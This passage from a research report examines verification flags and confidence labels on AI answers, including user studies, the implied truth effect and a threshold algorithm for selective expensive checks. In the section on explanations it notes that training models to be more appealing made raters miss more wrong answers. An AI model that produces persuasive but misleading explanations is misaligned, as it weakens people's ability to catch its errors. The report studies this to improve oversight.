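Two thresholds would serve both users. The system could label 200 answers "verified" and the next 450 "likely". Of the "likely" answers, 87% are right. But a third user who needed 90% accuracy would avoid them, even though 200 of them each have a 95% chance of being right.

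Levels can also come from counting how many checks an answer passes, which doesn't require a probability. For example, Saldivar and Slivinski's comparison of Theoria with whole-answer scores from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 implies roughly these results:

| Checks passed | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67 | 65 | 97% |
| Two | 42 | 37 | 88% |
| One | 31 | 23 | 74% |
| None | 45 | about 30 | about 67% |

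The order is as hoped, but the groups are small, and the 95% intervals for two checks (75% to 95%) and one check (57% to 86%) overlap.

People may not use every confidence level they are given. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) attached low, medium or high confidence labels to forecasts. When the forecast risk was 5% or 25%, people rarely decided differently with a medium label than with a high one. The experiment did not test AI answers.

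A simpler option is to publish the flag's measured precision. Knowing that 97% of answers verified at the 90% threshold were right would give the pharmacist enough reason not to rely on them. The student would still lose the 200 right answers that scored 80%. An overall figure can also hide differences between subjects, and measuring precision for each subject takes more data. Theoria verified 73 mathematics answers, of which 68 (93%) were right, but only five physics answers, of which four were right.

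### How people respond to confidence displays

Chatbots can fail to signal doubt where users need it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. A flag on answers like these would need to show where the answer applies. It would also need a date, because an answer that passes a check can become wrong when a policy changes.

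A confidence score doesn't necessarily help people decide. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

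| Display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| One score | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |
| Score for each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Step-by-step scores made people check less, and highlighted words made them agree with the model more. The scores came from the model itself and may have been overconfident, so a more reliable signal might have helped. The experiment didn't include a yes/no flag.

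Even accurate confidence scores may not help if people and the AI system find the same cases hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

Showing low confidence may affect people more than showing high confidence. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, participants agreed with the system less and took longer when it showed low confidence, though their performance didn't change measurably. High confidence had no significant effect on agreement or time. If flags work the same way, "unverified" would change people's behaviour more than "verified".

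The closest evidence on a "verified" label comes from a university course. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied AI-generated podcasts, question lists and study guides that a named teaching assistant had checked and that were labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". In interviews and feedback from 36 students, the label appeared to give them a reason to use the materials without stopping them from doing their own checking. The evidence is an interviewer's notes on what students said, not a record of what they checked. Exam marks rose in the half of the course that had the materials, but the other half had none, so the marks can't show the label's effect.

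Some people check answers regardless of the label. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could use both a chatbot and web search. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. Consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but using ordinary web search did not.

### What people infer from a missing label

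Labelling some items can change what people believe about the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, which studied news headlines rather than AI answers. They showed 12 true and 12 false headlines to 5,271 people. For some participants, half the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning rose, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third as large as the drop for headlines with the warning. In the warning group, 21.5% of participants said they thought the unlabelled headlines had been checked and verified.

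It can be rational to trust a headline more because it has no warning. Suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making mistakes. If they label only the false ones, 25 headlines get a warning, and 50 of the other 75 are true. A reader should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 67%. If the fact-checkers also label the 25 true headlines they examined, 25 of the remaining 50 are true, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

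A second experiment, with 1,568 people, tested this solution. It asked whether people would consider sharing each headline.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | – |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | – |

People who saw both kinds of label were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels, so the implied truth effect disappeared.

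Labelling only verified answers is the reverse of the first experiment. If the fact-checkers had labelled only true headlines, just 25 of the remaining 75 would be true, and readers should trust those less. Extending this to AI answers is an extrapolation, but some loss of trust in unverified answers would be justified, as long as readers don't treat them all as false.

A separate "not checked" label would remove some of the ambiguity. Without one, an answer that went unchecked because of a software error would look the same as one that a judge had rejected. Such errors were common when Gupta and colleagues ran Theoria.

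### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A system could show its reasoning and let users judge the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters judged each answer with and without the model's explanation. The researchers then scored the judgments made with explanations. They gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that raters had judged correctly and incorrectly without explanations. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

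Across seven models and five sets of questions, explanations from more accurate models didn't help raters more, and often helped less, mainly because raters missed more of the wrong answers. Training that makes a model's responses more appealing to people may contribute to this. Before Tulu 3.1 8B had this training, raters shown its explanations on school mathematics caught 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation. After the training, they caught 60%.

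Rewriting explanations in a clearer style gave inconsistent results, and adding expressions of doubt based on the model's confidence hardly helped. Two methods that added new information worked better:

- For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.
- For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

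Most of the raters were language models. In a small check on mathematics problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that explanations can mislead people. Participants with model-written explanations were less likely to detect errors in AI-extracted data.

These results weaken the argument that a readable record, such as Theoria's list of steps, lets users catch what the verifier missed. They support showing users the result of a separate check. A flag can do this if the check uses information the answering model didn't have.

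### What to do with unverified answers

A second check can recover some of the correct answers that the first one declined to verify. When Saldivar and Slivinski let Claude Opus decide which answers to verify, it accepted 52 of the 80 that Theoria had declined, and 42 of those 52 were correct. Accepting all 52 as well as Theoria's own 105 would raise coverage from 57% to 85% and lower precision from 91% to 88%, leaving only 28 answers for a more expensive check.

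A fallback can also use different information. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. One used only an archive of expert-written articles and usually declined when the archive didn't cover a question. The other searched the web. Reviewers assessed both versions' answers to 179 questions. The web version answered 82 questions that the archive version hadn't, while the archive version answered only eight that the web version hadn't.

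The extra answers came with weaker sources. Reviewers marked at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. An instruction to prefer listed websites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. A system that searches the web after its archive fails should therefore check the new answer too, instead of assuming it is as reliable as one from the archive.

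As a last resort, a person can check the answers. The Icelandic reviewers, who were social science students, received about €10.45 per answer. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that human review doesn't scale to answering questions live.

We can use this price to value a flag. In the opening example, the system verifies 40 of 100 answers, one of them wrongly. Reviewing all 100 would cost €1,045, while reviewing only the 60 unverified ones would cost €627. The flag saves €418 and lets one error through. If a reviewer would have caught that error, the flag is worth using only when the error costs less than €418. If an automatic check costing 10 cents were as good as the reviewer, the flag would save only €4, and it would make sense to check everything.

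### When to trust a cheap check

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* generalises this calculation. What the paper calls *weak verification* uses few resources and gives every answer a score. *Strong verification* uses more and decides whether an answer is right. The system can accept each answer, reject it or send it for strong verification.

Suppose running the full check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one as a loss of 5. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average loss is 10(1 − *p*) for accepting it and 5*p* for rejecting it. To minimize the average loss, the system should accept answers above 90%, reject those below 20%, and run the full check on the rest. A quick check that gave every answer 50% would send everything to the full check and save nothing.

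The user may see only "yes" or "no", but the system needs the score to decide which answers to check again. A first check that uses little compute and returns only a flag couldn't separate answers that are almost certainly wrong from those that are doubtful.

In practice, scores may be badly calibrated and the mix of questions may change. The paper's algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, therefore adjusts its two thresholds as it runs:

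1. It accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the expensive check.
2. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check. Otherwise it would never discover its own mistakes.
3. When the expensive check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm adjusts the upper threshold. With a 5% target, the threshold rises by 0.95 of a step if the answer scored above it and falls by 0.05 of a step if not. These moves balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold.
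4. Right answers adjust the lower threshold in the same way. Moves that result from random checks count for more, because each one represents many unchecked answers.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and any cheap check. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted without an expensive check is at most the target plus

(1 + 2η/*q*) / (η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ) / (3*Nq*)

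where *N* is the number of wrong answers so far, η is the step size and *q* is the smallest random share sent for checking. This allowance can be large. With η = 0.05, *q* = 0.1 and δ = 5%, a 5% target guarantees only 40% after 1,000 wrong answers and 8% after 100,000. The observed rates were much closer to the target. On the MATH benchmark, with a 5% target, both kinds of error ended between 4.3% and 5.3%.

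The guarantee limits the false acceptance rate, not the selective risk, so precision depends on the share of all answers that are right. If the system accepts 5% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, precision is 98.7% when 80% of all answers are right, but 68% when only 10% are.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored each proposal, and a program that knew the solution served as the expensive check.

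| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the algorithm solved almost as many puzzles with 46% fewer strong checks, which use more resources than weak ones. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak check ranked answers less well on those problems (AUROC 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easy ones), so more answers needed the strong check.

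On MATH, the expensive check was GPT-4o comparing each answer with the answer key. A system in use would have no answer key, so a person or another model would have to check the answers, and either could make mistakes. The guarantee wouldn't cover those mistakes, because it assumes the expensive check is correct.
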